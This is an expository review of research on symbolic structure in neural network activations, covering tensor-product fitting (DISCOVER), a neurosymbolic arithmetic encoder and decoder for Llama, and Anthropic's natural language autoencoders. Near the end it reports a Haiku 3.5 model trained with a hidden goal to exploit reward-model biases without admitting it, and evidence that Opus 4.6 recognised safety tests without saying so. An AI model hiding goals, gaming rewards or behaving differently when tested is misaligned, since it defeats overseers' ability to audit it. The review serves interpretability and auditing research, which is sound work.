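In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) call their method for finding such codes DISCOVER. Their first example is a network that reverses lists of up to six letters. Its encoder turns Q M Z into a vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder produces Z M Q from that vector alone. The researchers freeze the network and choose which fillers and roles to look for. They then train f, r, W and b to minimize the mean squared error between the formula's output and the encoder's vector. Finally, they give the frozen decoder the formula's output in place of the encoder's vector and count how often it still produces the whole list correctly.

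The fitted formula is a write map in the first section's sense, because it builds a whole activation from a description. The substitution tests this map by its effect on the network's behaviour.

The fillers are simply the letters, but there are several plausible ways to define the roles. For the letter M in the list Q M Z C, the group tried these:

| Role scheme | Role of M | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
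| left to right | second | 6 |
| right to left | third from last | 6 |
| bidirectional | one letter before it, two after it | 21 |
| neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| bag of words | present | 1 |

All ten copies of the reversing network learned the task perfectly. With bidirectional roles, the decoder still gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time in every copy. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, as expected for reversal, while left-to-right roles and the bag of words did poorly.

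The group repeated this with four network designs, including transformers, and three tasks: copying, reversing, and alternating letters from the two ends of the list. Bidirectional roles averaged 97.3% accuracy in the worst of the twelve combinations and more than 99% in the others. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, so that their original order didn't matter, the bag of words also worked reasonably well. But the best scheme for the sorting transformer reached only 87.1%, so either its code follows the formula loosely or the group didn't try the right roles.

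A good fit is informative because the formula is restrictive, whereas a sufficiently unrestricted map can fit almost anything. With left-to-right roles, for example, the formula requires the code for Q M Z minus the code for Q S plus the code for V S to equal the code for V M Z. Zhang and McCoy tested such analogies, with substitutions in up to three positions, on networks that copy or reverse lists of numbers. The vector computed from the codes for three lists was closest to the code for the correct fourth list 99.2% of the time.

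The method can also fail. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), McCoy, Linzen and colleagues introduced it under another name and found no suitable role scheme for a network that read lists of digits in both directions. That network was also less accurate at its own task (83%), so it may never have learned a reliable code for order.

McCoy and colleagues (2018) then tested four sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into one vector, and found that a bag of words usually fitted the vectors about as well as any structured scheme. The clearest exceptions came from a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. For an encoder that processes sentences as trees, a classifier gave the same answer for the formula's vector as for the encoder's own vector in 76% of cases when tree positions were the roles, and in 58% with a bag of words. Another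 encoder, Skip-thought, reached only about 37% with any scheme. They concluded that the training tasks then in use might not be enough to make a network represent structure robustly.

### Sentences inside language models

The 2026 experiments suggest that larger models trained on more text do represent it. McCoy and colleagues examined seven language models with open weights, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b. A language model produces one activation per token at each layer. The group used the activation at the full stop because it is the first position where a model that processes text from left to right has access to the whole sentence. To check this choice, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence word for word from that activation.

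For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, both with the real activations and with the formula's output using three roles for subject, verb and object. For lists of three to five nouns, it typically reconstructed more than 85% exactly from the real activations, and did about as well with the formula's output using bidirectional roles. Roles defined by the preceding word worked much less well, even though that scheme has 301 roles and the bidirectional one has 12.

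The group also used more complex sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". For these, roles based on word order worked clearly better than roles based on grammar, even when the group trained decoders to output a parse of the sentence. So the full stop seems to store mainly word order.

For these complex sentences, the decoder often did better with the formula's output than with the real activations it had trained on. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the decoder's accuracy was 71% with the real activations and 96% with the formula's output. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the model's code only roughly follows the formula, which provides a clean version of it. That is plausible, but the formula starts from the correct words and positions, so it can also restore words that the activation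 has lost. The comparison therefore shows what kind of structure the decoder relies on, but not how much of the sentence the activation still contains.

Zhang and McCoy measured the fit directly on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". The formula accounted for more than 90% of the variance in three models designed to produce sentence vectors, and more than 60% in three language models. Since only three words varied, much of the remaining variance probably depends on particular combinations of words, which a sum with one term per word can't express.

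### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

A separately trained decoder can pick up structure that the language model itself ignores. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced the activations inside GPT-OSS-20b and let the model continue on its own. They used six tasks from four domains:

- working out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3
- choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises
- predicting the result of a short Python program that changes a list
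- putting an English sentence into the passive, into the present tense, or into the form of a question.

The model's own accuracy was 76% on the logic problems, 94% on the passive and above 96% on the rest. The group left the fixed instructions and worked examples unchanged, then replaced the activation of every later token at all 25 layers with the formula's output. With the best role scheme, average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the model's own on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

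In that scheme, each token's activation contains one pair for the token itself and one for every earlier token. Each role combines two grammatical or other task-specific positions. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the activation at "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, at the verb". Schemes in which each activation encoded only its own token did worse, so the activations apparently combine information about several words.

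For this to work, the experimenters first had to write a procedure for each domain that assigns every token a role, such as "second letter of the list called y" or "adjective that modifies the object". In arithmetic, a digit's role also records whether it is negative and which operators came before it. Some of the input's structure is therefore already worked out before the formula is applied. A good fit shows that the chosen roles contain enough information to replace the activations, but the network may not make all the same distinctions, because the fitting can make surplus roles behave alike. For instance, bidirectional roles would also perfectly fit a network that uses left-to-right positions.

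More roles also mean more adjustable numbers, which alone could improve the fit. In the letter lists, though, 21 bidirectional roles fit better than 729 neighbour roles, and in the logic task the best scheme had slightly fewer roles than the scheme based on word order (1,772 against 1,956). On the other five tasks the best scheme also had the most roles, and on the three grammar tasks its lead over word order was small. Soulos and others showed in 2020 that a program can find the roles automatically, but McCoy and colleagues preferred to specify them so they could study how a network encodes a structure without also having to find out which structure it encodes.

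### Moving a word to another role

If an activation is a sum of filler-role pairs, it should be possible to change one pair and leave the others alone. To replace a word, the group computes

h′ = h − W(f_old ⊗ r) + W(f_new ⊗ r),

and to move a word to another role they keep f and change r. The constant b cancels out. In the small example, replacing "dogs" with "cats" in the object role changes the matrix for "cats chase dogs" to the rows (1,1) and (0,0). Unbinding then gives "cats" for both roles, so the subject is unaffected.

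These edits worked almost perfectly in the letter networks. GPT-OSS needs many edits at once, since the best scheme places a trace of each word in the activations of all later tokens. After them, the model should answer as if it had received a different input:

| Edit in GPT-OSS-20b | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| change the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to 8 | 97.8% |
| change one letter in a Python list | 99% |
| change which function the program calls | 95% |
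| swap the positions of two numbers | 97.8% |
| move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

For example, after an adjective edit on "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model answered as though the economists were polite. The average over all 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%, lower than all but one figure in the table, so some of the kinds not in the table must have failed more often.

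Changing only the word's own activation worked nearly as well for replacing the word, but was much less effective for moving it to a new role. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over more tokens than information about which word is present.

To test whether the edits changed grammatical structure or only word order, the group compared pairs of sentences such as "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". Moving "popular" so that it describes the librarian shifts it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences, but the grammatical change is different. If only word order mattered, the edit computed for one sentence would work on the other. With prepositional phrases like these, the edit computed for the matching structure succeeded at least 94% of the time, and the edit computed for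 the other structure succeeded at most 7% of the time. With relative clauses the difference was smaller, and in one condition the mismatched edit succeeded 61% of the time. So the edits affect grammatical structure, but in some constructions word order accounts for part of their effect.

Zhang and McCoy compared the formula with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of a network's activation with its value from another input. Their prompts had the form "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should continue with "linguist". The interchange intervention took the replacement value from a second run with "actor" in place of "linguist". The second method calculated the replacement value from the formula by changing the filler of the subject role. Across layers and word positions, the effects of the two methods had a correlation above 0.999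 in all three language models tested.

### Pairs the formula has never met

All these results are compatible with a network that has an unrelated vector for every combination, such as "cats as subject". The formula could fit such a network by acting as a lookup table. If each filler and role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each filler-role pair has its own entry in the matrix, and W can assign any vector to that pair. Subtracting one pair's vector and adding another's would still move a word.

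McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs while fitting the formula. For example, they might leave out every list with C in third place but keep lists with C elsewhere and lists with other letters in third place. The network had seen all the combinations during training. If its vectors for different combinations are unrelated, the fitted formula cannot predict the missing ones, and the best strategy is to place the known words correctly and the others at random. With n unseen pairs, this succeeds with probability 1/n!, or 1/6 for three pairs.

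The group first checked the reasoning on two networks whose codes they had designed. One used tensor products and the other used a random vector for each pair. The formula matched both networks when it was fitted to all the pairs, but it predicted pairs left out of the fit only for the network with tensor products.

The trained networks mostly gave the same result as the tensor product network. When several pairs were unseen, accuracy was well above chance in eleven of the twelve combinations of network design and letter task. The exception was the transformer that alternates letters from the two ends. Accuracy was also well above chance in all seven language models, though in some of them not at the earliest layer, and in every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, one of six. On the tuning examples, with two unseen pairs each, accuracy was between 94% and 100% for the other five tasks but 43%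 for arithmetic, where chance was 50%.

The successes often depended on a penalty during fitting that pushes the formula to use fewer dimensions, which makes a lookup table harder to learn. In the three language models used for tuning, accuracy with five unseen pairs was 0% without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. So several formulas can fit the same activations equally well on familiar pairs, but only some of them reveal a systematic code. This doesn't show that the penalty creates the structure, since the formula couldn't predict unseen pairs in the designed network that lacked the structure.

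### Turning the formula into a read map

DISCOVER computes activations from symbols, and Zhang and McCoy also run its formula in reverse to recover symbols from activations. They subtract b from h, apply an approximate inverse of W to recover the matrix, multiply it by the unbinding vector for a role, and compare the result with the known fillers. These steps are all linear, so they form a linear probe that needs no training of its own. These probes were about as accurate as trained ones, both for lists of six numbers and for the subject, verb and object of sentences. The same filler vectors worked for every position, which separately trained probes would not show.

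Inverting W is the hard part. In one set-up, W compresses 4,096 numbers into 256, so many different matrices give almost the same activation, and the researchers had to adjust the inverse using activations whose contents they already knew. In another, the sizes matched and an exact inverse should in principle have been possible. That inverse recovered the matrix from the formula's output but not from the network's real activations, even though the activations correlated closely with the formula's output.

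Writing can also succeed where linear reading fails. In some of the recurrent networks, linear probes identified the numbers at certain positions poorly, yet the decoder produced the right list almost every time when it received the formula's output. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the role vectors for "subject" and "object" point in the same direction, but the one for "object" is twice as long. Each sentence then gets the vector for its subject plus twice the vector for its object:

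| Sentence | Code |
|---|---|
| cats chase cats | (3,0) |
| dogs chase cats | (2,1) |
| cats chase dogs | (1,2) |
| dogs chase dogs | (0,3) |

All four codes are different, so a nonlinear decoder can recover both words. The codes lie on one straight line. Going down the table, the object changes only once, so a linear probe can identify it perfectly. The subject alternates, so no linear probe can get more than three of the four right. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks a concept, or that nobody could write the concept into its activations.

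### Symbols that hold approximately

McCoy and colleagues conclude that neither side in the old dispute was quite right. Symbols belong in the explanation, since editing them changes what the network does. But the edits succeed 90% of the time, and one would expect edits to an exact symbol system to succeed every time. They favour Smolensky's 1988 suggestion that networks approach symbol systems in some limit without reaching them. The deviations may be noise, or they may help a network handle the parts of language that don't follow strict rules. The experiments can't show which, because a simple program could solve every task in them perfectly.

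The results also only partly answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Networks often fail on new combinations of familiar parts. Kim and Linzen showed in 2020 that networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may learn to encode the combinations in its training data systematically without learning to encode new ones the same way. Their own test of unseen pairs doesn't address this problem, because the pairs were new to the formula but not to the network. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so some of the symbolic structure may come from that text.

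It remains unclear how a network would compute such codes, since standard designs don't include a tensor product. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, proposes that attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, does something similar. Each token has a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of that other token's value it receives. Dhayalkar compares keys to roles and values to fillers, so that a query for the subject would retrieve "cats". The retrieval is approximate. If the query scores 2 against the subject's key and 0 against the object's, attention returns 0.88 of "cats" mixed with 0.12 of "dogs". On this account, language models confuse variables when the variables' keys are too similar or when attention spreads over too many tokens.

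## Encoders and decoders attached to a finished language model

McCoy and colleagues looked for codes that networks had developed during training. Other researchers train a read map (an encoder) and a write map (a decoder) separately and attach them to a finished network without changing its weights. Two systems do this for language models. One, by Varun Dhanraj and Chris Eliasmith at the University of Waterloo, reads an arithmetic problem from a model's activations, solves it with a short program and writes the answer back. The other, from the AI company Anthropic, uses English text as its symbols, without fixing in advance what the text should be about.

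### Several symbols in one vector

Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*, rely on a vector symbolic algebra, a set of operations that combine and separate symbols encoded as vectors of one fixed length. The tensor product of a role and a filler with four numbers each consists of 16 products. Circular convolution, written ⊛, adds these 16 products together in groups of four and returns to length 4. For vectors x and y of length d, entry i of the result is

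(x ⊛ y)ᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ yₖ, with k = ((i − j) mod d) + 1.

Binding the role (0,1,0,0) to the filler (1,2,3,4) gives (4,1,2,3), which is the filler moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front. Only the second number of the role is nonzero, so each entry of the result is a single number from the filler, in the order y₄, y₁, y₂, y₃.

Unbinding convolves the result with the role's approximate inverse, which is made by keeping the role's first number where it is and reversing the rest. For (0,1,0,0) the inverse is (0,0,0,1). Convolving with it moves every number three places to the right, which is the same as one place to the left, so (4,1,2,3) becomes the original filler, (1,2,3,4). The recovery is exact because this role only shifts the filler. With most role vectors, unbinding returns a vector close to the filler.

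Bundling stores several pairs in one vector by ordinary addition. If a second role, (0,0,1,0), has the filler (4,3,2,1), binding them gives (2,1,4,3), and the bundle of both pairs is (6,2,6,6). Unbinding the first role now gives (2,6,6,6), which is the right filler plus a remainder of (1,4,3,2) from the other pair. The right filler can be recovered by comparing this result with the known fillers by dot product. The score is 56 for (1,2,3,4) and 44 for (4,3,2,1), so the right filler scores slightly higher. Dhanraj and Eliasmith use vectors of 2,048 numbers. At that length, randomly chosen vectors are almost perpendicular, and the remainder hardly resembles any particular symbol.

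In this notation, the question "What is 920 mod 895?", which asks for the remainder when 920 is divided by 895, becomes

x = n₁ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 9 + tens ⊛ 2 + ones ⊛ 0) + n₂ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 9 + ones ⊛ 5) + type ⊛ modulo.

Here n₁, n₂, hundreds, tens, ones and type are fixed label vectors. Unbinding n₂ and then hundreds gives an approximation of the second number's hundreds digit, and the closest digit vector should be the one for 8. The digit vectors are related by binding, so 3 is 1 ⊛ 1 ⊛ 1. For example, if 1 were (0,1,0,0), then 2 would be (0,0,1,0), and 3, which is 1 bound with 2, would be (0,0,0,1).

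The formula uses addition at the top level because addition is linear, as is convolution with a fixed label. A single matrix can therefore turn an activation into x if the activation already contains the digits and the problem type in a linearly readable form.

### One problem on its way through the model

The main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. The prompt contains two solved problems of the same type, followed by the question about 920 and 895. From there the system works as follows:

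1. The model processes the prompt as usual until layer 17, where the system takes the activation h of the last token.
2. A linear encoder turns h into a vector x of 2,048 numbers.
3. The system unbinds the problem type from x and compares the result with the vectors for eight known types. For this question the similarity is 1.03 for modulo and no more than 0.07 for any other type. If the highest similarity were 0.8 or less, the system would stop here and leave h unchanged.
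4. It unbinds the six digits, which should give 920 and 895.
5. It runs the Python function for modulo on these numbers, which returns 25, and encodes 25 as a vector.
6. A linear decoder turns that vector into 4,096 numbers, h_dec, and the system replaces h with ½h + ½h_dec.
7. The rest of the model runs on the new activation and produces the next token, which should be "25".

The numbers have at most three digits so that each is a single token. When an answer would be longer, the question is only about its last three digits, so the correct answer for 932 × 152 = 141,664 is 664.

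A program generated the problems, so the correct x is known for each one, and the researchers trained the encoder to reproduce it. They chose layer 17 because the encoder's error was lowest there. In earlier layers, the last token's activation doesn't yet contain enough information from the rest of the question. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suspect that in later layers the results of the model's own computation displace that information.

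They also take the encoder's success as evidence about the model. A linear map can only rearrange information already in its input, so they argue that the activation must represent the two numbers and the operation distinctly. This inference is fair for questions worded like those in the training set, but as with any probe, it doesn't show that the model uses the information in this form.

### What the system gets right

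Dhanraj (2025), in *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models*, a master's thesis, gives the results in full. The comparisons are with the plain model, with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and with LoRA, a method that trains small extra matrices inside the model. All figures are percentages of correct answers, from single runs:

| Problem type | Encoder and decoder | Plain model | Step-by-step prompt | LoRA |
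|---|---|---|---|---|
| modulo | 98.7 | 53.5 | 69.7 | 51.5 |
| multiplication | 95.6 | 1.1 | 25.3 | 4.5 |
| greatest common divisor | 94.2 | 62.6 | 93.2 | 74.5 |
| least common multiple | 87.3 | 2.5 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| square, then modulo | 58.9 | 7.0 | 32.7 | 5.5 |
| bitwise AND | 91.2 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| bitwise XOR | 99.4 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| bitwise OR | 97.6 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| addition (untrained) | 98.2 | 100.0 | 78.8 | 46.5 |
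| integer division (untrained) | 97.4 | 95.2 | 94.3 | 72.0 |

The published abstract summarises this as 15.4 times more problems solved than with step-by-step prompting and LoRA. That number is an average of the ratios for the eight trained problem types, and a few very low scores dominate it. For example, XOR has a ratio of 90 because step-by-step prompting solves only 1.1% of those problems. Averaging the scores first gives 90.4% for the system, 30.8% for step-by-step prompting and 20.7% for LoRA, so the system solves about three to four times as many. The average ratio is also unstable. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2025), gave it as 24.5 from broadly similar scores.

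Addition and integer division test whether the system avoids acting on problems it has no function for. The similarity check in step 3 should stop it from doing so. On one division question, the closest problem type was modulo, with a similarity of 0.57, well below the threshold. On questions about subjects such as philosophy and history, the similarity never reached 0.8. The plain model gets every addition problem right, but the full system gets 98.2%, so the check must sometimes let an addition problem through. LoRA has no such check, and its score on addition falls to 46.5%.

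The method also works on Llama 3.2 1B, which is about an eighth of the size, raising average accuracy over all ten problem types from 24.3% to 80.5%. It has more difficulty with varied wording. Dhanraj trained new encoders on only 1,000 problems, with several phrasings for each type, such as "Compute 920 squared modulo 895" and "(920^2) mod 895". The linear encoder got more than half a digit wrong per three-digit number on average, and the system's average accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 30.7% for the plain model.

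A small transformer that reads the activations of all the tokens, instead of only the last, raised the average to 93.1%. The test was small; a score of 8.3%, for example, corresponds to one right answer out of twelve. In *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding*, Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2026) report the same two averages and find that the transformer encoder performs much better on longer inputs, in tests with four-digit and six-digit numbers.

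This encoder works best at layer 2, where the activations are still close to the input tokens. It has 9.4 million trainable parameters, about as many as the linear encoder, but it can combine information from different tokens by itself. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about what the language model has computed, since the encoder may be getting most of its information directly from the question.

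### Why the decoder had to be retrained

Dhanraj and Eliasmith first trained the decoder to reconstruct real activations from the vectors that the encoder produced from them. This made the decoder (the write map) approximately the inverse of the encoder (the read map), but the decoder's output at layer 17 described a question.

In step 6, the decoder receives an answer, but in the example the model's own activation at that point represents two numbers and an operation, which the later layers rely on. A decoder trained only to produce activations for questions has no suitable way to represent "the answer is 25", and its output can disrupt later computation. So the researchers retrained the decoder on the final answers. They ran the whole model on a problem, measured the probability it gave to the correct token, and adjusted only the decoder to raise that probability. Accuracy increased during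 this training.

After that, nothing keeps the decoder close to the encoder's inverse. Passing the decoder's output for 25 back through the encoder might give a vector that doesn't resemble the one for 25 at all. The mixing in step 6 complicates reading further. Because the encoder is linear, encoding ½h + ½h_dec gives half of the original x plus half of the encoding of h_dec. The half from x still represents the original question, and it alone would give "modulo" a similarity of about 0.51.

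The retrained decoder may have learned only which change to the activation makes the model output the token "25". In every test problem the answer is the next token, so a correct output doesn't show whether the decoder did this or wrote the number 25 in a form that the model can calculate with. A follow-up such as "What is 920 mod 895, plus one?" would be more informative, provided the system wrote only the 25 and left the addition to the model. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard, which requires the network's own steps to match those of a symbolic procedure.

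One experiment in the thesis does require the model to use written information rather than repeat it. In the game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Dhanraj encoded the model's failed attempts, such as 3 × 6 + 6 − 11, as one vector and wrote it into layer 17, leaving the attempts out of the prompt. He trained the decoder with rewards for correct solutions. After about 200 problems, it did better than an untrained model given the same number of tries. But training could have improved the guesses even if the vector contributed nothing, and Dhanraj says the result needs more validation.

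### A calculator as the comparison

The Python functions do the arithmetic in this system, and none of the three baselines has access to Python. A fairer baseline would be the same model with an ordinary calculator tool, an approach usually called *program-aided reasoning*. According to the survey *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026), the language model translates a problem into a Python program and an interpreter runs it, which eliminates arithmetic errors. For a question like "What is 920 mod 895?", the program is one short line.

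Returning the result as text also avoids having to write it into activations. In the system in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Neurosymbolic Reasoning for Multilingual Tasks* (2025), the user receives the output of the code even if the model gives a different answer. The error rates in Dhanraj's thesis suggest that this would help the system described there too. At layer 17, its encoder misreads 0.49% of ones digits, 1.2% of tens digits and 0.57% of hundreds digits, and it always identifies the trained problem types correctly. With two numbers per problem, at most about 4.5% of problems contain a misread digit. If these rates hold for the test problems, printing the Python result would give at least 95% correct answers on the trained types. The system averages 90.4%, so about half of its mistakes occur after Python has computed the right answer.

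The thesis suggests that the score on squares is low because the model has to square a number and then take the remainder, and changing one activation at one layer may not be enough to redirect both steps. But the smaller Llama model reached 83% on the same type of problem, so the operation can't be the whole reason. The transformer encoder is a clearer case of failed writing, because it reads modulo problems with more than 99% accuracy but the model answers only 87.0% of them correctly.

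Working inside the activations has some advantages over a calculator. The model doesn't need to generate any code, and the extra computation is small compared with running the model. This approach would be most useful when a quantity is in the activations but not in the text, such as an intermediate result that the model has computed but not written down. Three-digit arithmetic doesn't test this, because the question contains everything the Python function needs.

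### English in place of formal symbols

A sparse autoencoder learns its own set of features, whereas Dhanraj and Eliasmith had to choose their symbols in advance and label every training example. It approximates each activation as a weighted sum of feature vectors, h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, chosen from a long list, and training pushes most of the weights to zero. Suppose the list contains (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8). The activation (1.2,1.6) can be written as 1.2 times the first vector plus 1.6 times the second, or as twice the third. A penalty on the total weight favours the single feature, because its total weight is 2 rather than 2.8.

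People can use such features both to read a model's activations and to change them, by strengthening or weakening a feature. But the features start out unnamed, so someone has to look at the inputs that activate each one and guess what it represents, as Dalal and colleagues did for neurons. Some concepts may also have no feature of their own. Dhanraj adds that no fixed list could include a feature for every number, whereas a vector symbolic algebra can build any number from its digits.

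An activation oracle is easier to use. It is a language model that takes an activation and a question about it, such as "What language is this text in?", and answers in words. Researchers can train one only on questions whose answers they already know for the activations they use.

Natural language autoencoders produce readable text without such labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for four of Anthropic's Claude models and several open ones. The part that writes the descriptions and the part that turns them back into activations both start as copies of the model under study:

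- The verbalizer receives a prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation h inserted in place of one token's embedding. It writes a text z of a few short paragraphs.
- The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of h.

Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the reconstructor's estimate and all activations are scaled to length 1. The group reports the result as the fraction of variance explained,

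1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The verbalizer and reconstructor can't start as unmodified copies of the language model, because such a verbalizer has never received an activation as a token and writes nonsense. The group first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read text snippets and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. After this training alone, the reconstructions explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

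Reinforcement learning then improves the verbalizer. In the open-model version, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each into a vector. If the vectors' squared errors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.3, so training makes the first description less likely and the third more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from the same descriptions by ordinary gradient descent. The fraction of variance explained rises to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

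The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, so a private code between the two parts would satisfy it equally well. In some early runs without the initial descriptions, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The final versions penalize drift from the initial writing style. The group tested for a hidden code by shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

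### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

In the best-known example, a rhyming couplet begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description mentions a rabbit several times.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original text into one vector and the edited text into another, and their difference Δ gave the direction of the change. They then modified the activation at the line break:

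h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One version was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time. Other attempts produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding a difference, like other edits, leaves most of h in place, and errors shared by both reconstructions cancel out. The group also tried replacing all of h with the vector for the edited text, rescaled to the right length. This had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning. So a write map can fail because it writes in the wrong place, even when the text is right.

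Since the edited text contains "mouse", the edit might only make that word more likely in general. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt includes a formula that rewards even numbers, but the user asks for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number. The group changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to the activation, even though the edited description did not specify which number to choose. The behaviour is fragile, and the group could not reproduce the original setup through Anthropic's public interface.

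### Descriptions that are partly false

The verbalizer's descriptions often include details that aren't in the text, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulation. For example, its description of a passage about Korean historical records included the false claim that the passage mentions the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones.

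Reconstruction doesn't remove these errors, because a false claim can still be useful. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle moves the reconstructor's estimate towards Korean history, which brings it closer to the true activation than naming none would. When the group deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction the most on average, a false but related claim less, and an unrelated claim least. The differences were too noisy to identify individual false claims, and the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout reinforcement learning.

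Anyone can compare claims about the input with the input. Claims about what the model is doing are harder to check, so the group looked for cases in which they could establish the truth in some other way. They ran all of these checks themselves:

- In five tests, they knew in advance what the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that follows from the conversation. The descriptions became more accurate with training, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification test with Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.
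- An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the group to suspect faulty training examples. They found examples with a translated question and an untranslated answer.
- In an arithmetic problem with the answer 491, they rigged a calculator tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491, and the descriptions suggested that it had computed this before using the tool. A separate analysis with sparse autoencoder features supported this account.

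The last case also matters for the comparison with a calculator, because a model can report an answer it has already computed instead of the tool result it receives as text.

The most demanding test used a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal, which was to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Its training included invented documents about a study of these biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and it then learned to exploit them without admitting it. An automated investigator with access to the descriptions could find the cause of the odd behaviour without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the investigator.

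But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so it had also learned about the invented study. It might detect chocolate in a recipe's activation and add the study from its own weights, even if the activation contained only the chocolate. The group acknowledges that a verbalizer could infer more than an activation contains. A linear probe or a sparse autoencoder is much less able to do this.

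Some claims can't be checked against a known answer. In safety tests, the descriptions sometimes suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. The group checked the descriptions for 50 tokens in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any of them referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. The share of conversations flagged exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the possibility of a test never appeared in the model's own text. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate, and adding a vector associated with being tested raised it. Both changes were in the expected direction, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model is 20% confident of being tested.

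Activation oracles also confabulate. The group fine-tuned verbalizers into oracles and found that rewording a question could change scores by up to ten percentage points. They prefer an unprompted description as evidence, because a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer. As starting points for oracles, the verbalizers worked better than an untrained copy of the model, but often only about as well as a simpler method that needs less compute, in which a model learns to reproduce the preceding text from an activation.

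### The two systems on the three tests

| Test | Arithmetic system | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| symbol round trip | nothing in the decoder's final training requires it | nothing in the training requires it |
| activation round trip | the goal of the decoder's first training, abandoned in the second | 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance |
| behavioural test | 58.9% to 99.4% correct, depending on the trained type | about half of the rabbit-to-mouse edits |

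The symbol round trip needs a looser definition for English than for arithmetic. The verbalizer samples its words at random, so it can describe the same activation differently each time, and a fair test would compare the meanings of the original and returned texts. The strict definition makes sense for arithmetic because the returned digits either match the originals or don't.

The activation round trip in the arithmetic system tested more than the symbols, because the first decoder learned from the encoder's raw output, whose 2,048 numbers can carry much more about a prompt than six digits and a problem type. Replacing that output with the exact vector for "920 mod 895" would remove this extra information. In a natural language autoencoder, by contrast, the decoder has to reconstruct the activation from the text alone.

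The scores on the behavioural test aren't directly comparable either. Dhanraj and Eliasmith trained their decoder to make the model give correct answers, then measured how often the model did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the reconstructor only to match activations, not to change what the model writes. Their success rate, though lower, is therefore stronger evidence that the text describes something the model was already using, at least for the rhyme.

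## What is gained when the symbolic layer can influence learning

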